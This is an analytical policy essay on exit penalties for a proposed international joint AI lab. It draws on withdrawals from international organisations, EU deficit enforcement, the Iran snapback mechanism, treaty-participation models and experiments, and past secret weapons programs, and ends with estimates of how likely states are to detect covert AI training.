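*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022. It finds that leaving damages a state's reputation as a reliable partner, which affects how investors and other governments judge its promises. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) explains that governments join international organisations partly to limit their own future choices, so outsiders may see leaving as backing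 out of a commitment.

This supports Tomz's view that reputation matters, but it is hard to know how much of the damage the exit itself causes. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also find that leavers tend to be losing power and already disagreeing with the other members, so investors and allies might have trusted them less anyway. A state that leaves an AI lab could instead be a rising power, and partners might overlook its record if they wanted to buy its models.

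About half of the states that withdraw from international organizations later return. The remaining members can therefore require a returning state to pay its penalty before they readmit it, provided they don't settle for a fraction of what it owes, as the WHO did. A lab could set the amount in its treaty. This would give the lab some leverage over a state that left after an election and might return after the next one, but none over a state that expected to win the AI race alone.

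A state that has given notice can also bargain with the other members before it leaves. By some counts, states carry out only about one in ten of their threats to withdraw. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and stayed. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas advise the other members not to treat a notice of withdrawal as final. A lab can follow that advice and still close its research to that member during the talks.

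Enforcement matters most when the first leaver is powerful, because others may follow. Most exits don't spread, but eight countries followed Britain out of the UN Industrial Development Organization between 2012 and 2017. Tough enforcement doesn't seem to drive members away. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that states aren't more likely to leave organisations that have it, though the states that most dislike enforcement may never have joined such organisations.

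### Reverse voting in the European Union

Members often protect an offender because they expect to need protection themselves. In November 2003, France and Germany both had budget deficits above the EU's limit of 3% of GDP, but the EU's finance ministers declined to take the next step towards sanctioning them. That step needed a qualified majority (a large majority of weighted votes), so a minority of governments could block it.

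Since 2011 the EU has used reverse voting for fines on euro countries. A fine the European Commission recommends takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. If ten equal members were judging an eleventh with a two-thirds threshold, ordinary voting would require seven to support the penalty, so four could block it. Under reverse voting, four supporters would be enough to keep the penalty, because rejecting it would take seven votes.

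The 2011 rules also allowed the EU to demand a deposit of 0.2% of GDP, which it could convert into a fine of the same size. In July 2016 the ministers found that Spain and Portugal hadn't done enough to reduce their deficits. Spain faced a fine of up to about €2 billion. Both governments asked for leniency, the Commission recommended fines of zero, and the ministers agreed in August.

Reverse voting made no difference because it protects a penalty only after somebody has proposed one. The reform had moved the decision to the Commission, which had its own reasons to be lenient. When Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker was asked earlier that year about leeway for France, he said the reason was "because it is France". But the leniency towards Spain and Portugal was defensible. Both had been through deep recessions, and by 2018 both had deficits below 3%.

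The size of the fine was probably part of the problem. In 2015 the EU did fine Spain about €19 million because the Valencia region had misreported its finances. A 2024 reform replaced the large deficit fine with smaller ones of up to 0.05% of GDP every six months. The Commission had argued that lower amounts would make the sanctions easier to use.

A penalty is easier to collect when the body enforcing it owes the offending state money. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €500,000 a day for continuing to mine coal at Turów, near the Czech border. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted about €68 million from EU funds due to Poland. A lab could do the same only while it still owed the former member something.

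Under Forethought's plan, the United States can block any penalty against itself. Even with reverse voting, it might hold the two thirds of the votes needed to escape a penalty, so the accused member's votes shouldn't count.

### The Iran deal's snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran removed even more discretion. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* describes the mechanism, known as snapback:

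1. A participant in the deal notifies the Security Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that continues Iran's relief from sanctions.
3. If it doesn't, the earlier UN sanctions return automatically.

Any permanent member of the Council could veto the resolution in the second step. So Britain or France could restore the sanctions alone, and Russia couldn't use its veto to protect Iran.

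Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025. The Council voted against continuing the relief on 19 September, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. The Europeans couldn't have waited much longer, because the resolution behind the mechanism was due to expire on 18 October. An expiry date can force members to choose between punishing an offender during promising talks and losing the power to punish it.

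Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the Europeans had lost the right to use snapback by breaking the deal themselves, and that the sanctions ended for good when the resolution expired. Iran makes the same case in the Tehran Times article *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC*. A similar dispute arose in 2020, when the United States tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the deal. Most of the Council held that it couldn't because it was no longer a participant.

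Russia and China could also obstruct enforcement. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the committee in charge of the sanctions had no chair and couldn't work. Russia and China rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts in April 2026 and vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate in September. Britain insisted that the sanctions still bound every UN member, and France said it would look for other ways to enforce them. The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* suggests that several Western states could set up their own monitoring team, as they did for North Korea.

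Snapback thus made it almost certain that sanctions would be imposed, but not that every state would enforce them. If a lab automatically imposes trade sanctions worth 100, but governments responsible for 40% of the trade ignore them, the leaver loses only 60. Automatic penalties work best when the lab can carry them out itself, for example by ending hosted access. For other penalties, the treaty should specify whether a member that is itself in breach can start the process. It should also appoint and fund the inspectors in advance, so that an ally of the leaver can't stop their work by blocking a renewal.

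### Keeping some room for mercy

An automatic penalty also falls on members with a good reason to leave. In the more pessimistic version of the earlier example, a member has a 40% chance of being forced out. The expected penalty must then be at least 30 to keep members who are tempted to leave, but states will accept at most 10.

A panel that can distinguish members that are forced out from those that are merely tempted to leave solves this. If it spares 80% of the first group but only 20% of the second, any penalty from 37.5 to 50 meets both conditions. A panel that spares half of each group is useless, because the penalty would have to be at least 60 and states would accept no more than 20. Discretion therefore helps only if the people who exercise it consider why a member is leaving, and allies voting on the penalty may not.

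Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member whose arrears reach two years' dues automatically loses its vote in the General Assembly, unless the Assembly finds that the causes were beyond the member's control. If the Assembly does nothing, the penalty stands. The rule's weakness is that a member can keep its arrears just below the threshold. As casquebleu noted in *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, the United States owed more than a year's dues in September 2025 but not quite enough to lose its vote in 2026.

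A lab could let reversible losses, such as the suspension of hosted access, begin automatically on the day of notice. Permanent losses, such as the loss of a deposit, could wait until an independent panel decides whether an excuse listed in the treaty applies. If members vote to spare a leaver that has no such excuse, the treaty could make them cover what the other members would have received, so that those that gain from a waiver pay for it.

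### Checklist for estimating q

A drafter can ask three questions about each penalty and should lower the estimate of q for each answer that falls in the middle column.

| Question | Answers that lower q | Possible change to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The leaver or its allies can block the penalty, or one body can decline to propose it | Apply the penalty by default, exclude the accused from the vote, and let more than one body start the process |
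| Who pays for enforcing? | One supplier bears most of the lost sales, or inspectors need a new budget every year | Share the supplier's losses among all members and fund the inspectors in advance |
| Who gains from waiving? | Members sell to the leaver, hope for its return, or expect to need mercy themselves | Limit the excuses, make those that vote for a waiver cover its cost, and fix the price of re-entry |

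## Whether harsh exit terms keep states from joining

Automatic penalties make it more likely that a departing state pays, but they also make membership riskier for a government that might need to leave. If such governments stay out, the lab could have strict rules and too few members. Most research on this problem concerns environmental and trade treaties.

### Why agreements can stay small

Two models in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) suggest that treaties without an outside enforcer achieve little when many countries share a resource. *The economics of international agreements* (Barrett, 1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, works through a simple case.

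Ten identical countries can each cut pollution, and every unit cut is worth 10 to each of the ten. Cutting q units costs a country q² ÷ 8, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country acting alone cuts 40 units, because any further unit would cost it more than 10. Members of an agreement also count the benefit to one another, so two members cut 80 units each, three cut 120 each, and so on.

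| Members | Each member cuts | Each member's net benefit | Each outsider's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – |

A third country gets 4,600 whether it joins or not, and Barrett assumes that it joins. A fourth would get 5,600 by joining, but it already gets 6,200 from the efforts of the other three, so it stays out. The agreement stops at three members and achieves about 12% of what full cooperation would add.

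An exit penalty doesn't deter a country from staying out in the first place. If all ten countries had somehow signed, one that left would get 32,600 instead of 20,000, so an expected penalty of 12,600 would keep it in. But a country that expects the other nine to sign can get the same 32,600 by never signing, without owing a penalty. To change that choice, the treaty would have to impose a loss on outsiders too.

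The limit of three comes from the costs and benefits assumed in the example. Barrett finds that under other assumptions, anywhere from none to all of the countries would join. But when many countries share the problem, large agreements form only if cooperation would add little. When a member leaves, the others cut less, which punishes the leaver, but in a large group this punishment is too small to deter leaving.

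Withholding the lab's products from outsiders would help here, as it did in the deposit example. If the members in Barrett's example could withhold 40% of the benefit of their cuts from outsiders, even the tenth country would gain by joining. But a lab can't deny outsiders the safety that comes from a slower race, so the more it exists to provide that safety, the closer it comes to Barrett's original example.

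### Why deeper agreements need harsher penalties

Founders might hope to attract members by dropping penalties altogether. Some researchers have concluded that penalties are of little use, because they found that states mostly keep their treaties with hardly any enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that states choose treaties they can easily keep. They compare the researchers to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and decides that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that orchestras with fewer rehearsals play easier pieces.

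They define a treaty's depth as how much it changes what states would have done without it. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Each could gain by secretly keeping its tariff high, and as the agreed cuts get larger, this gain grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. To sustain a 5% cut, each country must expect that cheating will bring two periods of high tariffs in return. Even a threat to end the treaty forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

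By this measure, EFAI looks shallow because its members can keep their national programs. Forethought's plan is deep for the United States, which would otherwise train frontier models alone, but shallow for New Zealand, which probably wouldn't. So if EFAI worked well without exit penalties, founders would learn very little about whether Forethought's lab could too.

### Whether every member needs the same terms

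Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, propose that a few committed states start an agreement and admit others in sequence, to achieve deep cooperation without keeping membership permanently small. The paper examines this strategy using the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their reasoning with an example of eleven states that each prefer a different pollution limit. If all eleven vote on a common limit, the majority chooses the limit that the sixth-strictest state prefers. If only the five strictest states join, they choose the limit that the third-strictest prefers. The smaller group cooperates more deeply, but the other six states go on polluting as they like.

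Gilligan argues that the trade-off between adding members and keeping limits strict comes from making every member accept the same limit. In Gilligan's model, one state proposes a list of members and a separate limit for each, and the treaty takes effect once every invited state accepts. The trade-off disappears because inviting a reluctant state doesn't loosen anyone else's limit. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals allowed its members different levels of pollution. It took effect in 1989 with countries that accounted for 82% of world consumption of the main chemicals.

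This reply works well for a lab's contributions, deposits and exit penalties, which can all differ between members, but less well for a ban on rival frontier training. Exempting a state that could build a frontier model would give it the advantage the other members fear. Founders can therefore offer a reluctant government a smaller penalty much more safely than a looser ban.

### What treaty records show

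Bernauer and colleagues (2013), in *Is There a "Depth versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, tested whether more demanding treaties attract fewer members by comparing participation in more than 200 global environmental treaties. Specific obligations reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement didn't. Treaties that offered members assistance attracted more countries, and so did those with procedures for settling disputes.

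These results are encouraging for a drafter who wants strong enforcement, but negotiators may include enforcement only when they know the likely members will accept it. Environmental treaties also rarely threaten members with large losses, so the results don't show how many states would join if the same treaties had much harsher penalties.

Evidence on exit clauses has a similar weakness. The 86 agreements that Finke uses to judge notice periods come from a 2010 study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau. About seven in ten of them require a state to wait more than four months before leaving, so governments are willing to accept some delay. But waiting is a mild burden compared with losing a deposit or a supply of chips, and the study doesn't cover states that refused to sign.

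Adding members can also make an agreement harder to deepen. The GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, have usually made decisions by consensus, and *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* considers whether this made their trade agreements less effective as membership grew. If a lab's exit penalties need to rise, its members should therefore agree on the increases before admitting others, since each new member with a veto could block them.

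### Easy exit as insurance

Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) compares an exit clause to insurance. A government that can't foresee how an agreement will turn out is more willing to sign, and to accept demanding terms, if it can leave when things go badly. But members have little reason to invest in an agreement that anyone can leave without penalty. Rosendorff and Milner find that trade escape clauses should be usable but carry a penalty, which fits this argument.

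This insurance may be more valuable in AI than in other fields. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI's risks and benefits unusually quickly, so they will probably want a plausible way out. A government that feels trapped might also break the agreement instead of leaving it openly.

Governments that fear AI may accept harsher exit terms. Finke notes that states agreed to unprecedented inspections under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they thought nuclear war would be intolerable. A lab founded after a serious AI accident could probably get states to accept harsher terms than one founded mainly to share costs.

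### How fines affected joining in experiments

In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) tested automatic fines on groups of three players. Over 18 rounds, players chose how much to produce. Producing more earned more money but raised everyone's risk of a disaster that would wipe out their earnings for the round.

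After three rounds, players in some groups could pledge limits, vote on them, and then decide individually whether to join the agreement. In some of these groups, members paid a fine for every unit above their pledged limit, and the experimenters divided the money among everyone who had joined.

Joining fell from 85% without fines to 80% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When players also rated one another, joining fell from 89% without fines to 67% with them, but this difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When players didn't rate one another, members kept their pledges about 91% of the time without fines and 98% with them.

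Output didn't fall, because most pledges required no real change. In the groups without ratings, 33% of members' pledges were below their own earlier output without fines, compared with 19% with fines. Del Ponte and colleagues had predicted that fines would fail for this reason. The fines were large enough to produce the best outcome for the group if everyone joined with an ambitious pledge, but players could avoid them by promising little or staying out.

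McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008) ran the coalition experiment mentioned in connection with deposits, in which members paid for enforcement themselves. *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions* also reports how often agreements formed. Players in groups of ten each decided whether to join an agreement to produce one unit of a shared good. The agreement took effect only if enough players joined.

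| Version | Members needed | How often an agreement formed | Average units produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost, cheating impossible | 3 | 96.2% | 4.10 |
| High cost, cheating impossible | 6 | 61.5% | 3.81 |
| Members can cheat and pay for enforcement | 6 | 53.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, but everyone must join | 10 | 88.5% | 6.31 |

Honest members bore the same total cost in the second and third versions, and agreements formed about equally often, so the prospect of fines doesn't seem to have put many players off. Joining suffered mainly because of the higher cost and the larger number of members needed to make it worthwhile. A lab should therefore keep inspections and custody cheap for honest members, even if it penalizes defectors heavily.

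As with the deposit schemes, requiring everyone to join worked much better. But fines didn't stop cheating in either version where members could cheat. In the third version, almost a third of members cheated even though the expected fine (4.8) was larger than the gain from cheating (4).

Both experiments fined members for breaking promises, but neither let players leave an agreement they had joined. The results are therefore better evidence about penalties for defection than about penalties for open withdrawal. The most useful finding for governments is probably that players made promises that required little of them, because a finance ministry could do the same and would have more time to work out how.

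### How many states the lab needs

A lab that can do without a reluctant state can set harsher terms. In the earlier example, the penalty must be at least 50 to keep members in. A state with a 20% chance of a forced exit would accept a penalty of up to 100, but one with a 30% chance would accept no more than about 44. A lab that needs only the first state can set the penalty at 60 and go ahead, but if it needs both, no penalty will work until it changes something else.

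EFAI and the "bridge powers" partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose are clubs of this kind. Losing one participant would leave them with less money, fewer chips or fewer researchers, but the others could continue. A few chip-rich states might even do better without a partner that wanted weak exit terms.

A joint lab with a monopoly needs the cooperation of every state that could build a rival. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals that would allow only a joint lab to train models above a certain size. One sets the limit at 10²³ floating-point operations and another at 10²⁴, far below Forethought's 10²⁷. A lower limit covers more of the dangerous work, but more states can train models above it, so more states have to join or agree to stay below it.

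Each of those states can hold out for better terms, and the states that matter most have the best alternatives to joining. Forethought's nine founding states could start without China, but they wouldn't have a worldwide monopoly until China joined or stopped its own frontier training.

One way to deal with a holdout is to penalize staying out. Forethought's test of good standing does this, because its trade penalty also applies to states that never joined. In the example, if staying out became worth 70 instead of 80, the state with a 30% chance of a forced exit would accept an exit penalty of up to 100 instead of 44. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that hadn't joined.

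This works only if outsiders believe the threat. It is strongest against a state that buys its chips from members and weakest against one that makes its own. It could also lead several outsiders to pool their resources in a rival lab, which would defeat the purpose of a monopoly.

### Comparing the remedies

A penalty that starts low and rises helps persuade states to join only if most forced exits would come early. Suppose a state has a 20% chance of having to leave within four years. A flat penalty of 50 costs it 10 on average. A penalty that rises by 20 each year, from 20 in the first year to 80 in the fourth, also costs it 10 on average if the chance of a forced exit is 5% every year. But if the chance is 10% in the first year, then 5%, 3% and 2%, the rising penalty costs it only 7.4.

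That pattern is plausible for a government that will soon learn whether the lab suits it. But another state could join, learn what it can, and leave while the penalty is still low. The lab can reduce this danger by holding back its most sensitive methods during the first years. It should also base the penalty on both what a member has learned and how long it has belonged, because a state that joins in year 5 gains access to much more advanced work than a founder had in year 1.

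Smaller members could face lower penalties. Suppose the United States would gain 300 by leaving and New Zealand would gain 12. If a leaver has a 60% chance of paying, it takes a penalty of 500 to offset the United States' gain but only 20 to offset New Zealand's. A common penalty of 500 might keep New Zealand from joining without making the lab any safer.

This remedy has little downside for the lab when small members join, but the largest member may refuse the largest penalty. A fair formula could base each member's penalty on the computing power on its territory and the number of its nationals in sensitive jobs. No member's penalty should be zero, because even a small state has know-how to sell.

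The treaty could waive exit penalties for listed causes, which would reassure governments most if the list covered the troubles they fear. Many would worry about an election that brings the lab's opponents to power. But if the treaty excused any exit after a change of government, a member could use an ordinary election to leave with the lab's know-how and avoid the penalty. The safest causes to list are events that a member can't easily bring about, such as the lab failing to provide promised access.

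Finke suggests that a non-member's realistic chance of building more advanced AI might count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which can sometimes justify leaving a treaty under international law. In a joint lab, however, letting members leave because an outsider could overtake it would free them to go just when they might need to combine their efforts. Founders could instead let members suspend payments but keep the ban on rival programs.

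Nuclear treaties often let each state decide for itself whether extraordinary events justify leaving. This makes signing easier but leads to disputes, as with North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Having an independent panel decide instead would be harder to abuse, though some governments would see it as a loss of sovereignty.

If the treaty takes effect only when enough states join, no state has to pay deposits or give up a national program before then. For a monopoly lab, the threshold should count frontier computing power as well as states, since nine members without the main chip owners could achieve little. The penalty should also lapse if membership later falls below the threshold, so that the remaining members can leave a lab that no longer works.

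The last states needed to reach the threshold can demand concessions. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only when countries with 55% of developed-country emissions had ratified it. Once the United States refused, the protocol needed Russia's ratification. A somewhat lower threshold would weaken this bargaining power but also let some states wait outside while the rest go ahead.

**The lab could offer larger benefits instead of larger penalties.** Bernauer and colleagues' result on assistance favours this remedy, and it is the only one here that gives a state a reason to join even if it never expects to leave. Benefits work best when outsiders can't buy them and departing members can't keep them, such as guaranteed computing time on the lab's newest models. They are expensive, though, because the lab has to provide them to all its members every year, whereas it imposes a penalty only when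 a state leaves.

For a club, lower penalties for smaller members seem the best first step, because they remove an obstacle to joining with little downside. A monopoly lab would probably need an entry threshold, generous benefits, and some loss for capable states that stay out. Even all three might not persuade a government to join if it expects to win a race alone.

### Failures before and after signature

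Some governments reveal their objections during negotiations by asking for reservations, statements that exempt a state from part of a treaty it signs. The Vienna Convention generally allows reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they would defeat its purpose. If several states ask to be exempt from the same penalty, it is probably too high or too vague. The founders should change it before they ban reservations, because otherwise those states may refuse to sign.

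Shallow pledges are harder to spot because they look like success. If a state promises the lab 20 million computing hours a year but had already planned to give it 15 million, the treaty adds only 5 million. Similarly, a promise not to train frontier models adds nothing if the state wouldn't have trained them anyway. Founders should ask for each government's existing plans before negotiating contributions.

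Other problems appear only after states sign the treaty. A parliament may refuse to ratify it once it sees the exit terms, or a government may ratify it but delay depositing the instrument of ratification. A member may also carry out every duty in the treaty while using its vote to keep future duties small. Its compliance record would not reveal this, so the lab should also track whether members agree to larger training runs and stricter inspections as its work advances.

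## Whether penalties turn open withdrawal into secret programs

A member that dislikes the lab's terms can comply, leave, or keep its seat and run a rival program in secret. The last option is a danger only if the lab restricts what members do outside it, as Forethought's would and EFAI apparently wouldn't.

### When secrecy beats leaving

Let O be the value of leaving openly before any penalty, and E the expected exit penalty. C is the value of a secret program before any punishment, p is the chance that the others detect it, and F is the penalty if they do. Leaving openly is then worth O − E, and a secret program is worth C − pF. A state that won't comply prefers to leave openly only if:

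E ≤ pF + O − C

Suppose a state values an open program at 70 before any exit penalty (O) and a secret program at 60 before any punishment (C). The other members have a 0.3 chance of finding the secret program (p), and the punishment is 100 (F). The secret program is then worth 60 − 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average, so an exit penalty above 40 makes secrecy the better choice. This assumes that the other members punish every secret program they find. If they punish only 80% of them, an exit penalty above 34 is enough.

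In this example, raising the exit penalty above 40 keeps no additional state honest. If honest membership is worth 45 to a state, an exit penalty of 25 is enough to keep it from leaving, and it has no reason to run a secret program worth 30. If honest membership is worth only 20, the state leaves when the penalty is below 40, and stays but runs a secret program when the penalty is above 40. An exit penalty can keep a member honest only if honest membership is worth more to it than a secret program.

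A secret program may be worth more inside a joint lab than under an ordinary arms control treaty, because the cheating state keeps learning from its partners. If that raises C to 80, the limit on the exit penalty falls to 20. The state that valued honest membership at 45 would now rather cheat, since a secret program is worth 50 to it.

A worse act always has to carry a higher expected penalty than a milder one, a principle the economist George Stigler called marginal deterrence. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970), he pointed out that a thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take five thousand. An exit penalty of 50 and a defection penalty of 100 appear to follow this principle, but if a secret program has a 30% chance of being detected, its expected penalty is only 30. To make open exit the better choice, the defection penalty would have to be at least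 133, or 400 if the chance of detection were 10%.

Penalties should also rise with the size of a secret program. If the treaty takes a member's whole deposit for any undeclared work, the penalty gives a member that has already started a small project no reason to keep it small. The treaty should reserve the largest penalty for a frontier training run.

### Secret weapons programs under existing treaties

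The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave on three months' notice without penalty. Iraq, Libya and Syria all stayed in the treaty and ran secret nuclear programs, so its formal exit terms can't have driven them to secrecy. Leaving would still have hurt them, because every other government would have concluded from the notice that they probably wanted a bomb.

Fear of attack probably explains most of Iraq's secrecy. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then expanded its hidden work. An open exit would have invited another strike and deterred foreign suppliers. International inspectors mainly checked the sites Iraq had declared and discovered the full program only after the 1991 Gulf War. Syria had a similar reason for secrecy. Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert in 2007, and the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2011 that the building had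 very likely been a nuclear reactor.

Libya was already under sanctions, so penalties for leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would have hurt it less. But it relied on a black market in nuclear equipment run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, and leaving openly would have drawn attention to its purchases. It gave up its nuclear weapons program in December 2003 after secret talks with the United States and Britain.

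North Korea tried both secrecy and withdrawal. In 1993 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium, but it suspended the withdrawal and agreed the next year to freeze its plutonium program. In October 2002 the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium, which removed much of the benefit of secrecy. It left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. North Korea also had artillery within range of Seoul, which made attacking it riskier than attacking Iraq or Syria. On this reading, it could expect to lose unusually little by leaving. But it also feared an American invasion, which gave it a reason to want a bomb whatever the treaty's terms.

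The Soviet biological weapons program had the least to do with exit costs. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also allows withdrawal on three months' notice, and it has no inspectors. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, and a Soviet withdrawal might have led it to resume making them. Secrecy was therefore worth more to the Soviet Union than open exit. If C is 60, O is 40, p is 0.05 and F is 100, the limit on the exit penalty is −15, so the other members would have to pay the state to leave openly. The Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, fourteen years after the convention took effect.

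None of these cases isolates the effect of exit penalties, because none compares the same government under mild and harsh exit terms. The record also omits undiscovered programs. Still, the cases suggest that governments care more about air strikes, sanctions and rivals' reactions than about the wording of a withdrawal clause. A lab's exit penalty would add to those consequences, so a drafter who counts only the treaty's penalties will set E too high.

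### The chance of finding undeclared training

The limit on the exit penalty depends heavily on p, and recent research gives some idea of how large p might be. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide detection into monitoring known data centres, tracking new chips, and finding hidden sites. They expect the first two to remain feasible, since inspectors can shut down a site they know about and only a few companies make the chips. Finding hidden sites is likely to fail first, as the number of chips needed for training falls.

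Koopmanschap and Barten think that most sites with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100 chips are detectable, mainly by satellite, if nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

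The importance of those sizes depends on where a lab sets its limit on outside training. If each chip does about 400 trillion useful operations a second, a site with 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ operations, and a site with 100,000 chips would need under ten months. The ban that Scher and colleagues propose starts at 10²⁴ operations, which the smaller site would reach in about three days. A lab with a lower limit is less likely to detect a breach.

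Sales records can help find missing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced.

Other forecasters are more optimistic. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, reports an estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. A secret program using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that such a program would succeed in its scenario below 10%. Rodriguez and Cox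 report in their summary of the plan that a program using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones.

The other members are also more likely to catch a slow program. If they have an 11% chance of finding it each year, they have about a 30% chance over three years and 69% over ten. In the opening example, that would raise the limit on the exit penalty from 40 to about 79.

These estimates are uncertain, and they come from people who favour such a deal. The project's post, *Additional research for Plan A*, says that team members had different intuitions about covert programs. In the comments, a reader quotes the group's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power before the deal without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence". The reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100 equivalents, a substantial amount, though a reply notes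 that this doesn't account for the chance of detection. The word "unambiguous" matters for a lab too, because members that must vote on a penalty may not act on ambiguous evidence.

A secret program can also be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to finish first. Another reader of the scenario argues that China would benefit from the deal anyway, because the deal would slow the United States down. A lab member might similarly see a secret program as insurance that takes little effort while its partners keep to the limits. A drafter should therefore include more in C than the chance of finishing first.

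People may be a better source of evidence than satellites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates spies, whistleblowers and official interviews as highly feasible and estimates that these methods could be ready within a year. Inspectors can follow up on what these sources report by visiting suspect sites. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspections will become less effective as developers get better at training models across many smaller sites.

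### Staff and methods from the lab

Plan A is meant to keep useful knowledge away from secret programs. According to a reply in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, new algorithms spread to secret programs but computing power doesn't. The plan therefore lets AI improve mainly through more chips and tightly limits new algorithms.

Keeping new algorithms out of secret programs would be harder in a joint lab, because its members' researchers help to develop them. Suppose the lab's training run takes 100 days, and one member has a secret program with 2% of the lab's computing power. The same run would take the secret program 5,000 days, or almost 14 years. If the lab discovers a method that needs only a tenth of the computing power, the secret program could use it to finish in 500 days. Giving members access to sensitive methods in stages therefore reduces the value of cheating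 as well as the value of leaving. The lab could also follow Plan A and rely more on larger training runs than on new methods, but this would cost more.

The lab has an advantage over weapons inspectors because it knows who has learned its methods. Scher and colleagues propose using interviews and whistleblowers to enforce limits on research. The lab could ask staff who go home to accept interviews for a few years, and it would have reason to investigate if several specialists from one country stopped publishing or became unreachable. Most people who leave will have ordinary reasons, so these signs should never be treated as proof of a secret program. The lab could also promise that researchers who report a secret program will keep their unvested pay and can settle in another member state.

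### Why states resist inspection

More inspection would raise p, but governments often refuse it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the monitoring needed to show that a state is complying can also threaten its security, because inspectors may learn where the state is weak or what to attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring reveals enough to reassure the other states without exposing the monitored state too much.

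Even a state with nothing to hide may turn inspectors away. Iraq obstructed them for years after it had destroyed its banned weapons, partly because Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think he might still have some. A lab that treated every refusal as proof of a secret program would sometimes punish an innocent member.

AI data centres raise the same problem, because one building may hold military work, company secrets and the models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verifying their agreement could leak sensitive information. A joint lab avoids part of the problem because members already share its main data centres, but the lab would still need access to some national ones.

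Better technology could reduce what inspectors have to see. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes chips that would confirm specific facts about their use. The owner would always know what was being revealed and could refuse to reveal it. According to Astral Codex Ten, monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years to prepare, and Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars. Until the technology works, founders should expect p to be lower than the technical estimates suggest, since they mostly leave out political resistance.

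### Making open exit the better choice

The simplest remedy is to reserve most of the penalty for cheating. If the other members can impose a penalty of at most 100, the penalty for open exit in the example should be no more than 40, and the remaining 60 should apply only if the member is caught cheating. Better detection lets the lab set a higher exit penalty. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the limit from 40 to 60 without increasing the penalty for a member caught cheating.

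A treaty can also offer a partial amnesty to members that disclose a secret program. Suppose a new government discovers that its predecessor started one. If it confesses, it loses the full penalty of 100. If it quietly closes the program and still has a 30% chance of being found out, it expects to lose only 30, so it stays silent. Confessing would be the better choice if the penalty for it were below 30. But that penalty also has to exceed whatever the country gained from the secret work, or members could cheat for a while and then confess at a profit. If the gain was 20, the penalty for confessing should be between 20 and 30. The offer should end once inspectors have started asking about the site, because by then they learn less from a confession.

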